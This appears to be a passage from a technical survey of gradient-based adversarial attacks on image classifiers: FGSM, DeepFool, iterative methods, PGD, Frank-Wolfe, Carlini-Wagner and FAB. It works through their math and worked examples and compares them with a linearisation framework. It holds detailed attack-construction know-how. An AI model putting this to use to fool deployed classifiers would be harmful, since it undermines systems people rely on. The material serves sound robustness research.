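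Since FGSM is exact for logistic regression, the worst-case loss of that model has a formula. The model computes w·x + b and has two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. Its loss on an input is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the model is right. The worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget lowers m by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m)).

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on this loss directly. Their printed version also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for y = 1. They compared it with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In the adversarial version the norm is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide enough margin.

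For a deep network, FGSM maximises only the linearised loss, which grows linearly with ε, while the actual error rate does not. Akhtar and Mian cite a result by Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, where the error rate under FGSM stayed between 63% and 69% as ε increased from 2 to 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the classifier on every image, however large they made ε.

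### Cross-entropy and the margin

Most classifiers train with the cross-entropy loss J = −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the correct class. Suppose the classifier labels the clean input correctly, so that y is also the predicted class k. Let zₗ be the logit of class l, pₗ its probability and vₗ = ∇zₖ − ∇zₗ the gradient of the gap between the predicted class and rival l. Differentiating the loss gives

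−∇J = Σ pₗvₗ, with the sum over all classes l other than k.

FGSM therefore steps against an average of the gap gradients, weighted by the probabilities of the rival classes, whereas the margin attack on the logits steps against only the gap gradient vᵣ of the runner-up r.

With two classes, the sum has one term, p_r·v_r. The closed-form solutions do not depend on the gradient's length, so the positive factor p_r has no effect, and FGSM and the margin attack give the same perturbation. With more classes, the two attacks can differ because the terms for different rivals may have opposite signs in the same coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues mention a related obstacle in softmax regression (multi-class logistic regression), where a single perturbation usually cannot align with every class's weight vector.

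The picture with logits of 5.0 for "dog", 3.2 for "cat" and 1.1 for "ostrich" shows how this happens. The softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.14 and 0.02. Let the classifier be linear with two input coordinates, and let the gap gradients be (3, 3) for "cat" and (−30, 9) for "ostrich". Then

−∇J ≈ 0.139·(3, 3) + 0.017·(−30, 9) ≈ (−0.09, 0.57).

"Ostrich" has a low probability, but its gradient is steep enough to determine the sign of the first coordinate. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, FGSM takes the step (0.2, −0.2), while the margin attack takes (−0.2, −0.2). FGSM leaves the gap to "cat" at 1.8 but brings the gap to "ostrich" from 3.9 down to −3.9, so it changes the label. The margin attack narrows the gap to "cat" only to 0.6, so the label does not change.

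The result reverses if the gaps are 1 and 1.1 and their gradients are (3, 3) and (−4, 1). The two attacks take the same steps as before, but now the margin attack brings the first gap to −0.2 and succeeds, while FGSM leaves gaps of 1 and 0.1. Neither objective is always better, even for a linear classifier. A later section covers the empirical comparison on real networks. The two attacks become more alike when the runner-up is far more probable than the remaining rivals, because its term then dominates the sum.

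### Logits or probabilities

Balda and colleagues define the scores as class probabilities, so their margin is pₖ − pᵣ. Its gradient is

∇(pₖ − pᵣ) = (pₖ − pᵣ)·Σ pₗvₗ + pᵣvᵣ.

The first term has the same direction as FGSM and the second has the same direction as the logit margin, so their attack is a compromise between the two. When pₖ is close to 1, the runner-up has about twice the weight it has in FGSM. In the first example above, the gradient is about (0.35, 0.82), and the attack takes the same step as the logit margin attack.

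A practical drawback of probabilities is that they saturate. If a network is very confident, all the pₗ in these formulas are tiny, and so is the gradient. In exact arithmetic this would not affect the norm-constrained attack, since the scale of the gradient cancels. But saturation can greatly lengthen the step of the minimum-norm attack, because the step's length is L/‖∇L‖q, and extreme probabilities increase this ratio.

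Rounding can also distort the gradient. In a two-class problem with 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability p_y rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the rival's by about 17. Software usually computes that class's contribution to the cross-entropy gradient from p_y − 1, which is then zero. The rival's probability is still above zero, so the computed gradient accounts for raising the rival's logit but not for lowering the correct one, and FGSM can step in the wrong direction. When the gap is a little over 100, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, leaving a computed gradient of zero.

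Carlini and Wagner found that such rounding explained the apparent success of defensive distillation. This defence trains a network on the probabilities that another network produces. Both networks divide their logits by a constant before the softmax during training, but the defended network skips this division in use. With a constant of 100, the average ℓ1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and the loss gradients were almost always zero. FGSM and L-BFGS therefore failed, but Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use logits, succeeded on every image they tried.

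Dividing the logits by 100 again before computing the loss restored the gradients, and L-BFGS worked. Carlini and Wagner cite an earlier study in which FGSM still failed, and say they cannot explain why. The formula for ∇J shows that dividing the logits changes only the overall scale of the gradient and the weights of the rivals, so once rounding is no longer a problem, either the weights are poor or the linear approximation fails over the length of the step.

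Carlini and Wagner also compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on MNIST, each combined with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. In one set of runs with random target classes, the margin on logits always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 size of 3.41. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, with an average size of 4.11. The same margin computed on probabilities succeeded in only 74% of cases, and its successful perturbations had an average size of 15.06. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but the probability margin did worse in these runs.

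Part of this gap comes from the penalty and does not carry over to FGSM. Carlini and Wagner explain that the gradient of a probability is tiny near the clean image and grows enormously on the way to the adversarial one, so no fixed constant keeps the objective and the penalty in balance. FGSM uses a norm budget, which needs no such constant. They also found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve. A linear approximation taken at the clean image should therefore describe logits much better than probabilities.

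### Lowering only the predicted class's score

Balda and colleagues also test an attack, Algorithm 2, that lowers only fₖ, the score of the predicted class, and ignores the other classes' scores. They introduce it to avoid the search over all the other classes that the full margin requires. For a standard network this saves little computation, since one forward pass produces every score and the linearised margin also needs only one gradient.

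If the scores are softmax probabilities, Algorithm 2 is equivalent to an existing gradient attack. Because J = −log pₖ for a correctly classified input, ∇pₖ = −pₖ∇J, so under any norm the step that lowers pₖ fastest also raises J fastest. With an ℓ∞ budget, this is FGSM. Balda and colleagues report that Algorithm 2 performs competitively with FGSM, and with their definition of the scores the two should match apart from rounding.

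With logits, the shortcut of attacking zₖ alone can increase the margin. Suppose ∇zₖ = (1, −2) and the only rival has ∇zᵣ = (3, −2). The ℓ∞ attack on zₖ takes the step (−ε, ε), which lowers zₖ by 3ε but lowers zᵣ by 5ε, so the margin grows by 2ε. Probabilities avoid this problem when there are two classes because they sum to one, so any decrease in pₖ raises the rival's probability by the same amount. With ten classes, the predicted class can remain the most probable at only slightly above 0.1 if the other nine share the rest evenly. A low pₖ makes a change of label more likely but does not guarantee it, as Balda and colleagues acknowledge.

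### Small changes in many coordinates

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the linearised margin can fall by up to ε‖∇L‖₁. This norm sums the gradient's absolute values over all coordinates, so the drop can be large even though no pixel changes by more than ε. This is the dual-norm form of the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made for a single linear unit.

Part of the explanation is that a perturbation with a small ℓ∞ norm can have a large ℓ2 norm. If all n coordinates move by ε, the ℓ2 norm is ε√n. For a colour image with 150,528 coordinates and ε = 0.007, that is about 2.7, or 388 times the change in any one coordinate. The sign step also points in a good direction. If the gradient entries follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it lowers the linearised margin by about 80% as much as the best step of the same ℓ2 length.

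As the number of coordinates n increases, ‖∇L‖₁ grows only if the average magnitude of the gradient's entries shrinks more slowly than 1/n. For example, splitting every pixel of an image into four, each with a quarter of the original weight, leaves the gradient's ℓ1 norm unchanged and halves its ℓ2 norm.

Ribeiro and Schön construct a regression problem where this happens. Each of m features equals y/√m plus independent noise with standard deviation 1/√m, where y is the number to predict. A linear model that gives every feature the weight 1/√m averages out the noise, leaving a typical error of 1/√m. The ℓ2 norm of its weights is always 1, while the ℓ1 norm is √m. For a linear model, an attacker with budget δ can raise the absolute error by exactly δ times the dual norm of the weights. With δ = 0.1, going from 100 features to 10,000 cuts the typical clean error from 0.1 to 0.01. The error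 an ℓ∞ attacker can add rises from 1 to 10, while the error an ℓ2 attacker can add stays at 0.1.

In one of Ribeiro and Schön's simulations, models with more features than training examples became steadily more accurate on clean data as the number of features grew. They also became more robust to ℓ2 attacks but less robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Whether high dimension makes a model vulnerable therefore depends on the norm that limits the attacker and on how the model's weights are spread.

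## Iterative attacks as repeated convex programmes

FGSM and the other closed-form attacks compute one gradient at the clean input and use it for the whole perturbation. An iterative attack takes smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and solving a new linearised programme at each new point. The benefit depends on how quickly the linear approximation loses accuracy with distance.

### The linearisation error

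Take a smooth loss J, meaning that its gradient changes by at most B times the ℓ2 distance moved. Then

|J(x + η) − J(x) − ∇J(x)·η| ≤ (B/2)·‖η‖₂².

The bound comes from following the straight line from x to x + η. A fraction s of the way along, the gradient differs from ∇J(x) by at most B·s·‖η‖₂, and averaging s from 0 to 1 gives the factor of ½. If an ℓ∞ attack moves all n coordinates by ε, the bound is Bnε²/2, so linearising becomes riskier as n grows, even if the change per pixel stays fixed.

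Suppose the attacker divides a step of ℓ2 length ε into T steps of length ε/T and computes a new gradient before each. The error of each step is at most (B/2)(ε/T)², so the total error is at most Bε²/(2T). Taking ten steps reduces this bound to a tenth but requires ten times as many gradients.

In a ReLU network, the error is zero until a unit switches or a different rival becomes the runner-up. Beyond that point it can grow in proportion to the distance. In the running example, L = 1 and ∇L = (2, −1, 2) at the clean input, where the third hidden unit, with weights (3, 1, −2), is off. Suppose that this unit's input is −0.4 and that the other two units stay on throughout. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 0.5 may lower coordinate 3, expecting the margin to reach zero. The margin falls to 0.6 over the first 0.2 of the step, but then the third unit switches on and the margin rises at a rate of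 8, ending at 3.

Two steps of 0.25 do better. After the first, the third unit is on, the margin is 1 and the gradient is

(2, −1, 2) + 5·(3, 1, −2) = (17, 4, −8).

Coordinate 1 now has the largest entry. Lowering this coordinate by 0.25 switches the third unit off again and brings the margin to zero. The second linear approximation was also inaccurate, since it predicted a margin of −3.25, but it identified a useful coordinate to change.

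### DeepFool

DeepFool solves the minimum-norm programme repeatedly. With two classes, each iteration linearises the margin at the current point and moves to the nearest point where the approximation is zero. With a single input coordinate, this is Newton's method for finding a root. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues identify the general case as the normal flow method, a version of Newton's method for systems with more unknowns than equations.

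Suppose the margin is e^(−η) − 0.5, which reaches zero at η = 0.6931. At η = 0 the margin is 0.5 and its slope is −1, so the first step goes to η = 0.5. The next two steps go to 0.676 and 0.6930. Because the margin flattens as it falls, each step stops short of the boundary, and repeating them never crosses it. Multiplying the total by 1.02 gives 0.707, which changes the label.

With more than two classes, let k be the class predicted for the clean input. One iteration then works as follows:

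1. For every rival l, compute the gap cₗ = fₖ − fₗ and its gradient vₗ at the current point.
2. Divide each gap by the dual norm of its gradient to get the distance cₗ/‖vₗ‖q to that rival's linearised boundary.
3. Take the minimum-norm step onto the nearest of these boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise start again from the new point.

As with "cat" and "ostrich" earlier, the nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose one rival has a score gap of 0.8 and a gradient norm of 2, while another has a gap of 1.0 and a gradient norm of 5. Balda and colleagues linearise the gap to the first, whose boundary is 0.4 away, whereas DeepFool steps towards the second, whose boundary is 0.2 away.

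Balda and colleagues account for this by replacing their margin with the gap to the class that DeepFool selects. Their minimum-norm programme then reproduces a DeepFool iteration exactly. With two classes, the unmodified programme already gives the same step, because there is only one other class to select. DeepFool repeats the selection in every iteration, so a perturbation that starts towards "ostrich" may end at "cat".

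Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. One reason is that DeepFool minimises each step separately, which need not minimise their sum. Suppose the first ℓ2 step is (−1, 0), and the new linearisation then requires coordinate 2 to fall by 1. The total perturbation is (−1, −1), with norm 1.41, although (0, −1) satisfies the same linear condition with norm 1. An attacker could avoid this by minimising the size of the total perturbation in every programme, which would be closer to the sequential convex programming that Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. compare DeepFool to.

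DeepFool can also go too far in a single step. If the margin is 2 − η − η², the first linearisation has slope −1, so the first step goes to η = 2. The algorithm stops there because the label has changed, but the boundary is at η = 1. A search back along the line would find this shorter perturbation, but DeepFool does not include one.

### The basic iterative method

The norm-constrained programme also has an iterative form. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied FGSM repeatedly with a small step size α:

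η₀ = 0, ηₜ₊₁ = Clip(ηₜ + α·sign(∇J(x + ηₜ))).

The Clip function sets any perturbation entry outside the interval [−ε, ε] to the nearest endpoint and keeps the pixels in their valid range. With one step and α = ε, the basic iterative method is FGSM.

Kurakin and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 255, a step size of 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose the number of steps heuristically so that the perturbation could reach the limit ε while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

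For ℓ∞, a sign step followed by clipping exactly solves the convex programme of maximising the linearised loss over all steps of ℓ∞ size at most α that keep the total perturbation within ε. Both limits apply to each coordinate separately, so the best step moves each coordinate in the direction that increases the linearised loss until it reaches one of the limits. The sign step moves each coordinate by α in that direction, and clipping shortens the move if it would take the total perturbation past ε.

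The same argument fails for ℓ2. Suppose the budget is 1, the current perturbation is (1, 0), the step size is 0.5 and the loss rises fastest along (1, 1). Stepping in that direction and scaling the result back to length 1 gives about (0.97, 0.25). The best point within both the budget and the step size is about (0.875, 0.484), which raises the linearised loss by about 60% more than the rescaled step does.

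Kurakin and colleagues also wanted to cause more interesting mistakes than an untargeted attack on ImageNet, which may only make a network confuse two breeds of sled dog. Their least-likely class method targets the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image. Each iteration is a small targeted FGSM step, so it still solves a norm-constrained programme.

### Balda and colleagues' Algorithm 1

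The iterative procedure in Balda and colleagues' second paper divides the budget equally. It starts with η₁ = 0 and repeats two operations T times:

- Linearise the objective at ηₜ plus an optional random offset.
- Find the best step with ℓp norm at most ε/T under this linearisation, and add it to ηₜ.

By the triangle inequality, T steps of size at most ε/T add up to a perturbation of size at most ε in any ℓp norm. Every partial sum also stays within this budget, so the procedure needs no projection or clipping to enforce it. With cross-entropy as the objective, p = ∞ and no offset, the procedure is the basic iterative method with α = ε/T, apart from the limits on pixel values.

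The match depends on that step size. For ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues use 20 steps of size 1, which add up to 20, so clipping can take effect. A coordinate that moves the wrong way in two of the steps can still end at 18 − 2 = 16. Algorithm 1 with T = 20 uses steps of size 0.8, so the same coordinate ends at 16 × 0.8 = 12.8. In Algorithm 1, a coordinate can use its full budget only if its gradient never changes sign.

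The printed pseudocode returns η_T, which leaves out the last step and, for T = 1, would give no perturbation at all. It should return η_{T+1}, since Balda and colleagues elsewhere describe the perturbation as the sum of T vectors. In their experiments, "Algorithm 1" means the single-step attack on the margin, and "Algorithm 1-T" means the iterative version with T steps.

### Projected gradient descent

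*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to train networks to resist attacks and became the usual reference for the method. As *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes PGD, the attacker adds a random perturbation within the budget to the input, then takes signed gradient steps from there. After each step, a projection returns the perturbation to the nearest point within the budget. Under ℓ∞, this is the basic iterative method with a random start.

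Balda and colleagues describe PGD as a special case of their procedure with a random offset of size up to ε in the first iteration and none afterwards, which is only approximately right. Their procedure computes the first gradient at the offset point but adds the resulting step to η₁ = 0, so the offset is never part of the perturbation, whereas PGD uses it as the perturbation's starting value.

The difference matters when the loss has several optima. For example, both attacks can be used to minimise the earlier one-coordinate margin, 1 − max(0, η − 1) − max(0, −η − 2), with a budget of 3.5 and ten steps of 0.35. PGD starts at a point drawn uniformly between −3.5 and 3.5. If it starts above 1, it moves right to 3.5, where the margin is −1.5, and if it starts below −2, it moves left to −3.5, where the margin is −0.5. Anywhere else, the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. It therefore succeeds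 with probability 4/7, and at least one of five independent runs succeeds with probability about 99%.

Algorithm 1 fails with every offset. At best, its first step moves η from zero to 0.35 or −0.35. The algorithm computes later gradients without an offset, and the gradient is zero at both points, so the attack stops.

A random start also changes the total step length that PGD needs. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the steps have size 0.01 and one coordinate starts at 0.06. If every step lowers this coordinate, ten PGD steps bring it only to −0.04, while Algorithm 1 reaches −0.1. To reach any point in the budget from any start, PGD needs steps that add up to 2ε, and it then needs the projection to stay within the budget.

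The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly inaccurate. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2018) points out that the textbook method steps in proportion to the gradient, while ℓ∞ PGD performs steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm. Steepest descent takes the step of a given size that most reduces the linearised objective, and that step depends on the norm used to measure size. When minimising a function f, the ℓ∞ step of size α is −α·sign(∇f). Each PGD step therefore solves a small norm-constrained programme centred on the current point.

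Chen and colleagues also explain why the standard gradient step works badly here. The gradient near a clean image is small, so the attacker needs a large step size to make progress. Once the gradient grows, the same step size moves the perturbation far outside the budget, and the projection keeps returning it to nearly the same place. The length of the sign step, by contrast, does not depend on the size of the gradient.

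### The Frank-Wolfe attack

PGD and Algorithm 1 search a small ball around the current point. The Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, searches the entire permitted set and then moves only part of the way to the point it finds.

Chen and colleagues applied it to targeted attacks, where f is the classification loss for the target class. At the perturbation ηₜ, the linear approximation of f is f(x + ηₜ) + ∇f·(η − ηₜ). Only ∇f·η varies with η, so the linear minimisation step is to minimise ∇f·η subject to ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε. This is the norm-constrained programme with the full budget, and for ℓ∞ its solution is the corner

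sₜ = −ε·sign(∇f(x + ηₜ)).

The attack then moves a fraction γ of the way towards this corner:

ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ + γ(sₜ − ηₜ) = (1 − γ)ηₜ − γε·sign(∇f(x + ηₜ)).

If the attacker starts at η₀ = 0 and takes one step with γ = 1, the result is −ε·sign(∇f(x)), which is the targeted form of FGSM. Balda and colleagues' one-step attack with a random offset also takes the full step to a corner, but linearises at a random point within the budget instead.

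No projection is needed because ηₜ₊₁ is a weighted average of two points in the ball, and the ball is convex. The triangle inequality gives the same result, since ‖ηₜ₊₁‖ₚ ≤ (1 − γ)ε + γε = ε. Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021), in *Frank-Wolfe and friends*, make the weighted-average argument for any convex set and add that every iterate is a weighted average of the starting point and the extreme points chosen so far.

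The Frank-Wolfe update adds a term, −γηₜ, to a PGD step of size γε, which pulls the perturbation back towards zero. Chen and colleagues regard this as the method's main advantage, because it favours smaller perturbations. If a gradient entry never changes sign, the corresponding coordinate moves by ε(1 − (1 − γ)ᵗ) in t steps. With γ = 0.1, it moves by about 0.65ε in ten steps, whereas PGD with steps of 0.1ε from the clean image moves it by the full ε.

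This advantage depends on the step sizes and on stopping once the attack succeeds. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) gives γ = 2/(t + 2) as a standard choice. If t starts at zero, the first step has γ = 1 and uses the whole ℓ∞ budget. Coordinates whose gradients keep the same sign then stay at the limit.

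Avoiding the projection saves little time under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, where projecting means clipping or rescaling. It saves more under other norms. According to *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022), for p other than 1, 2 and ∞, linear minimisation takes time proportional to n, while projection requires an iterative approximation that takes longer as the required accuracy increases.

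### What the convergence guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues measure progress by the Frank-Wolfe gap, the amount by which the linearised loss could still fall within the budget. For ℓ∞ it equals

g(ηₜ) = ε‖∇f‖₁ + ∇f·ηₜ, with the gradient taken at x + ηₜ.

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at stationary points, where no permitted direction lowers the linearised loss.

Assume that f is smooth with constant B, and let D be the largest ℓ2 distance between two points in the budget. A Frank-Wolfe step lowers the linearised loss by γg(ηₜ), and the linearisation error is at most BD²γ²/2, so

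f(x + ηₜ₊₁) ≤ f(x + ηₜ) − γg(ηₜ) + BD²γ²/2.

Let Δ be the difference between the starting loss and the lowest loss within the budget. The total decrease over T steps cannot exceed Δ. Adding up the inequalities and dividing by γT therefore shows that the average gap is at most

Δ/(γT) + γBD²/2.

If the step size is proportional to 1/√T, both terms are too. The smallest gap over T steps is then O(1/√T), so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Chen and colleagues prove a bound of this form for their algorithm, which also uses momentum.

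The constants can be large. The opposite corners of an ℓ∞ budget are 2ε√n apart, or about 52 for a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels with ε = 0.05. The smoothness assumption is a more serious problem, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches, and no finite B satisfies the assumption there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks in general do not satisfy it. They defend it with evidence that batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, makes the loss considerably smoother. This evidence makes the theorem more plausible as a guide, but it does not show that the assumption holds.

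Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only a nearly stationary point, which may not fool the classifier. In the one-coordinate example, the gradient at the clean input is zero, so that input is already stationary and the gap is zero before the attack takes a step.

### Momentum, away steps and pairwise steps

Plain Frank-Wolfe can zigzag. When the best point lies on a face of the permitted set, successive linear minimisation steps may alternate between the corners of that face, and the iterates approach the solution slowly. Chen and colleagues' algorithm steadies the direction by replacing the current gradient with a running average,

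mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·∇f(x + ηₜ),

and choosing the corner that minimises mₜ·η. Their convergence bound contains the factor √((3 − β)/(1 − β)), which grows from √3 without momentum to √21 at β = 0.9. The theorem therefore allows for momentum but gives no reason to expect that it speeds up the attack.

Two further variants, which Korotkova and Katrutsa also adapted to attacks, track the corners that make up the current perturbation and the weight of each. An ordinary step with γ < 1 multiplies all the old weights by 1 − γ, so the weight of a badly chosen corner shrinks slowly and never reaches zero. Wolfe's away step, from 1970, moves away from the worst tracked corner, where the linearised objective is highest. A pairwise step transfers weight from this corner to the new best one.

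Suppose the perturbation has weight 0.6 on a bad corner a and 0.4 on another corner b, and the linear minimisation step picks a third corner c. With γ = 0.2, the three methods give these weights:

| Step | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Frank-Wolfe | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Away from a | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Pairwise, from a to c | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The away step multiplies every weight by 1 + γ and then subtracts γ from the weight on a, which removes a if γ is large enough. Korotkova and Katrutsa's printed update instead sets the weight on a to γ, which is 0.2 in this example, so the weights sum to 0.68 instead of 1. They also state the attack as maximising the loss but use the gradient of that loss in the linear minimisation step. This would lower the loss, so the attacker has to reverse the gradient's sign.

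The record of corners is most useful under an ℓ1 budget. Each corner of the ℓ1 ball changes a single coordinate, so an attack that starts at zero alters at most t coordinates in t steps, and away or pairwise steps can restore some of them to their original values. According to Braun and colleagues, researchers proved in 2015 that the away-step method converges linearly for strongly convex functions, so the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor over a fixed number of steps. An attacker cannot rely on that result because a network's loss is not convex in its input.

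### Why the framework does not recover the Carlini-Wagner attack

The attack by Carlini and Wagner puts the size of the perturbation and the condition on the label into one objective. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the ℓ2 version as

minimise ‖η‖₂² + c·max(0, max zₗ(x + η) − z_target(x + η)), with every pixel of x + η between 0 and 1.

The inner maximum is over the logits zₗ of all classes other than the target. The penalty is positive when any of these logits exceeds the target's and zero otherwise. As in the L-BFGS attack, the attacker searches for a value of c that changes the label with as small a perturbation as possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) also presents the penalty as a way to solve the minimum-norm problem.

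Linearising the penalty shows how close the two approaches are. Suppose only one rival matters, and let A > 0 be the gap the attacker must close and a its gradient. The objective becomes ‖η‖₂² + c·max(0, A + a·η), which is convex, and its solution is

η = −min(c/2, A/‖a‖₂²)·a.

When c is at least 2A/‖a‖₂², this is the minimum-norm solution, the same step DeepFool would take towards that class. In the running example, treated as a gap of 1 with gradient (2, −1, 2), the threshold is 2/9 and the solution is −(1/9)·(2, −1, 2). A smaller c gives a shorter step in the same direction, which does not reduce the gap to zero.

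Carlini and Wagner minimise the sum using the network's real logits instead of this linearisation. They use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each coordinate's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. Adam's steps do not solve a norm-constrained or minimum-norm programme, and the result depends on the network's curvature, Adam's settings and the search over c. Balda and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner among the targeted attacks that their framework covers by fixing the rival class in the margin. This classification captures a similarity between the objectives but leaves out the penalty and the optimisation method.

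The ℓ∞ and ℓ0 versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack are further from the framework. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that the ℓ∞ norm is hard to optimise as a penalty because it penalises only the largest entry. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every entry that exceeds a threshold τ, and lower τ until the attack fails. But for a linearised objective with a fixed budget, the ℓ∞ solution is just the sign of the gradient. Their ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixels that contribute least each time, until the attack fails.

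### Exact and approximate matches

In the abstract of their first paper, Balda and colleagues say they recover "variants of" existing attacks, while in their second paper they refer to special cases. "Variants" suits the iterative attacks better. The table below omits limits on pixel values and gives the ℓ∞ version of each attack except Carlini-Wagner, which is in ℓ2.

| Attack | Objective | Programme at each step | Number of steps | Randomness | Match with the framework |
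|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | Norm-constrained, budget ε | 1 | None | Exact |
| DeepFool | Gap to the class with the nearest linearised boundary | Minimum-norm | Until the label changes | None | Exact for each iteration, once the margin uses DeepFool's class |
| Basic iterative method | Cross-entropy | Norm-constrained, budget α, then clipping | min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) in the original | None | Exact for T steps of size ε/T, approximate for the original settings |
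| PGD | Cross-entropy | Norm-constrained, budget α, then projection | Set by the attacker | Random start, which stays in the perturbation | Approximate |
| Algorithm 1-T | Margin | Norm-constrained, budget ε/T | T | Optional offset, used only for the gradient | Balda and colleagues' own attack |
| Frank-Wolfe | Loss for the target class | Norm-constrained, budget ε, then a partial move | Set by the attacker | None | Exact for one full step, otherwise the same programme with a different update |
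| Carlini-Wagner | Squared size plus a penalty on logits | None; Adam works on the non-linear objective | Many, repeated for each c | None in the basic form | Not recovered |

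## Adding constraints beyond a norm budget

The closed-form attacks limit only the size of the perturbation. An attacker may also have to keep every pixel in its valid range, preserve some property of the input, change only a few pixels or produce a particular ranking of the classes. Balda and colleagues count the ability to add constraints among the advantages of the norm-constrained programme, which stays convex if the new constraints are convex. This is because if two points satisfy all the convex constraints, so does every point on the segment between them. A solver can therefore still find the best perturbation for the linearised model, but there may no longer be a formula for it.

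### Limits on pixel values

The pixel-range constraint requires 0 ≤ xᵢ + ηᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i. A common shortcut is to solve the programme without this constraint and then clip each perturbed pixel to [0, 1].

Clipping is exact for a fixed ℓ∞ budget because, as in the basic iterative method, both limits apply to each coordinate separately.

Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, the coordinates share one budget, so when clipping shortens the change to one pixel, it frees budget that the attacker could have used on other pixels. In the running example, L = 1 and ∇L = (2, −1, 2), so the minimum-norm ℓ2 solution is about (−0.22, 0.11, −0.22). If the clean input is x = (0.05, 0.5, 0.5), this would take the first pixel to −0.17. Clipping limits that pixel's change to −0.05 and leaves a linearised margin of about 0.34.

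The exact solution also lowers the first pixel by 0.05, which reduces the linearised margin by 0.1. Changes to the other two pixels must reduce it by the remaining 0.9. Their part of the gradient is (−1, 2), with squared length 5, so the smallest sufficient change is −(0.9/5)·(−1, 2) = (0.18, −0.36). The full perturbation (−0.05, 0.18, −0.36) brings the linearised margin to zero. Its ℓ2 norm is 0.41, compared with 0.33 without the pixel-range constraint.

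This solution is also a clipped gradient step, but of a longer step. Writing dᵢ for the entries of ∇L, the exact ℓ2 solution always has the form

ηᵢ = −λdᵢ, clipped so that xᵢ + ηᵢ stays between 0 and 1,

with the same λ for every pixel. In the example, λ rises from 1/9 to 0.18. As λ grows, each pixel moves at a constant rate until it reaches the end of its range and stops. The linearised margin is therefore a piecewise linear function of λ, with at most one kink per pixel. An attacker can sort the kinks and find the right λ in time proportional to n log n for n pixels.

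The pixel range can also make the minimum-norm programme infeasible. In the example, the first pixel can lower the margin by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, the second by 0.5 and the third by 1, for a total of 1.6. If L were above 1.6, no valid image would fool the linearised classifier.

For ℓ1, the attacker changes the pixel with the largest |dᵢ| until it reaches the end of its range, then moves on to the pixel with the next largest |dᵢ|, and so on until the budget runs out. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the single-coordinate solution is never valid for a budget above 1. The table compares clipping with the exact solution in the running example. For ℓ1, the first and third pixels tie, and the clipped attack in the table picks the first.

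| Fixed budget | Margin after clipping | Lowest margin within the range |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ℓ2, ε = 1/3 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ℓ1, ε = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 |

Even for ℓ∞, clipping is exact only if the budget is fixed. The minimum-norm ℓ∞ solution changes every pixel by 0.2, and clipping leaves a margin of 0.3. To reduce the margin to zero, the attacker has to change the second and third pixels by 0.3 instead of 0.2.

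### FAB and ℓ1-APGD

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses exact solutions of this kind in an iterative attack called FAB. At each step, FAB selects a rival class as DeepFool does. It then finds two points on that rival's linearised boundary within the pixel range, the one closest to the current image and the one closest to the clean image. The next image is a weighted average of these two points.

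The second starting point helps keep the image from drifting further from the clean one than necessary, which can happen in DeepFool. After the label changes, FAB also moves part of the way back towards the clean image and searches for the boundary again, so one overly long step does not determine the final result.

Their later attack, ℓ1-APGD, from *Mind the box* (2021), is a form of projected gradient descent for ℓ1 budgets that projects onto the set of perturbations satisfying both limits. Earlier attacks projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped, which can give a different result. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a gradient step produces the perturbation (−0.5, 0, −0.4) at x = (0.05, 0.5, 0.5). Projection onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.2 from the magnitude of each nonzero entry, giving (−0.3, 0, −0.2). Clipping then gives (−0.05, 0, −0.2), which uses only half the budget. The nearest perturbation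 that satisfies both limits is (−0.05, 0, −0.4).

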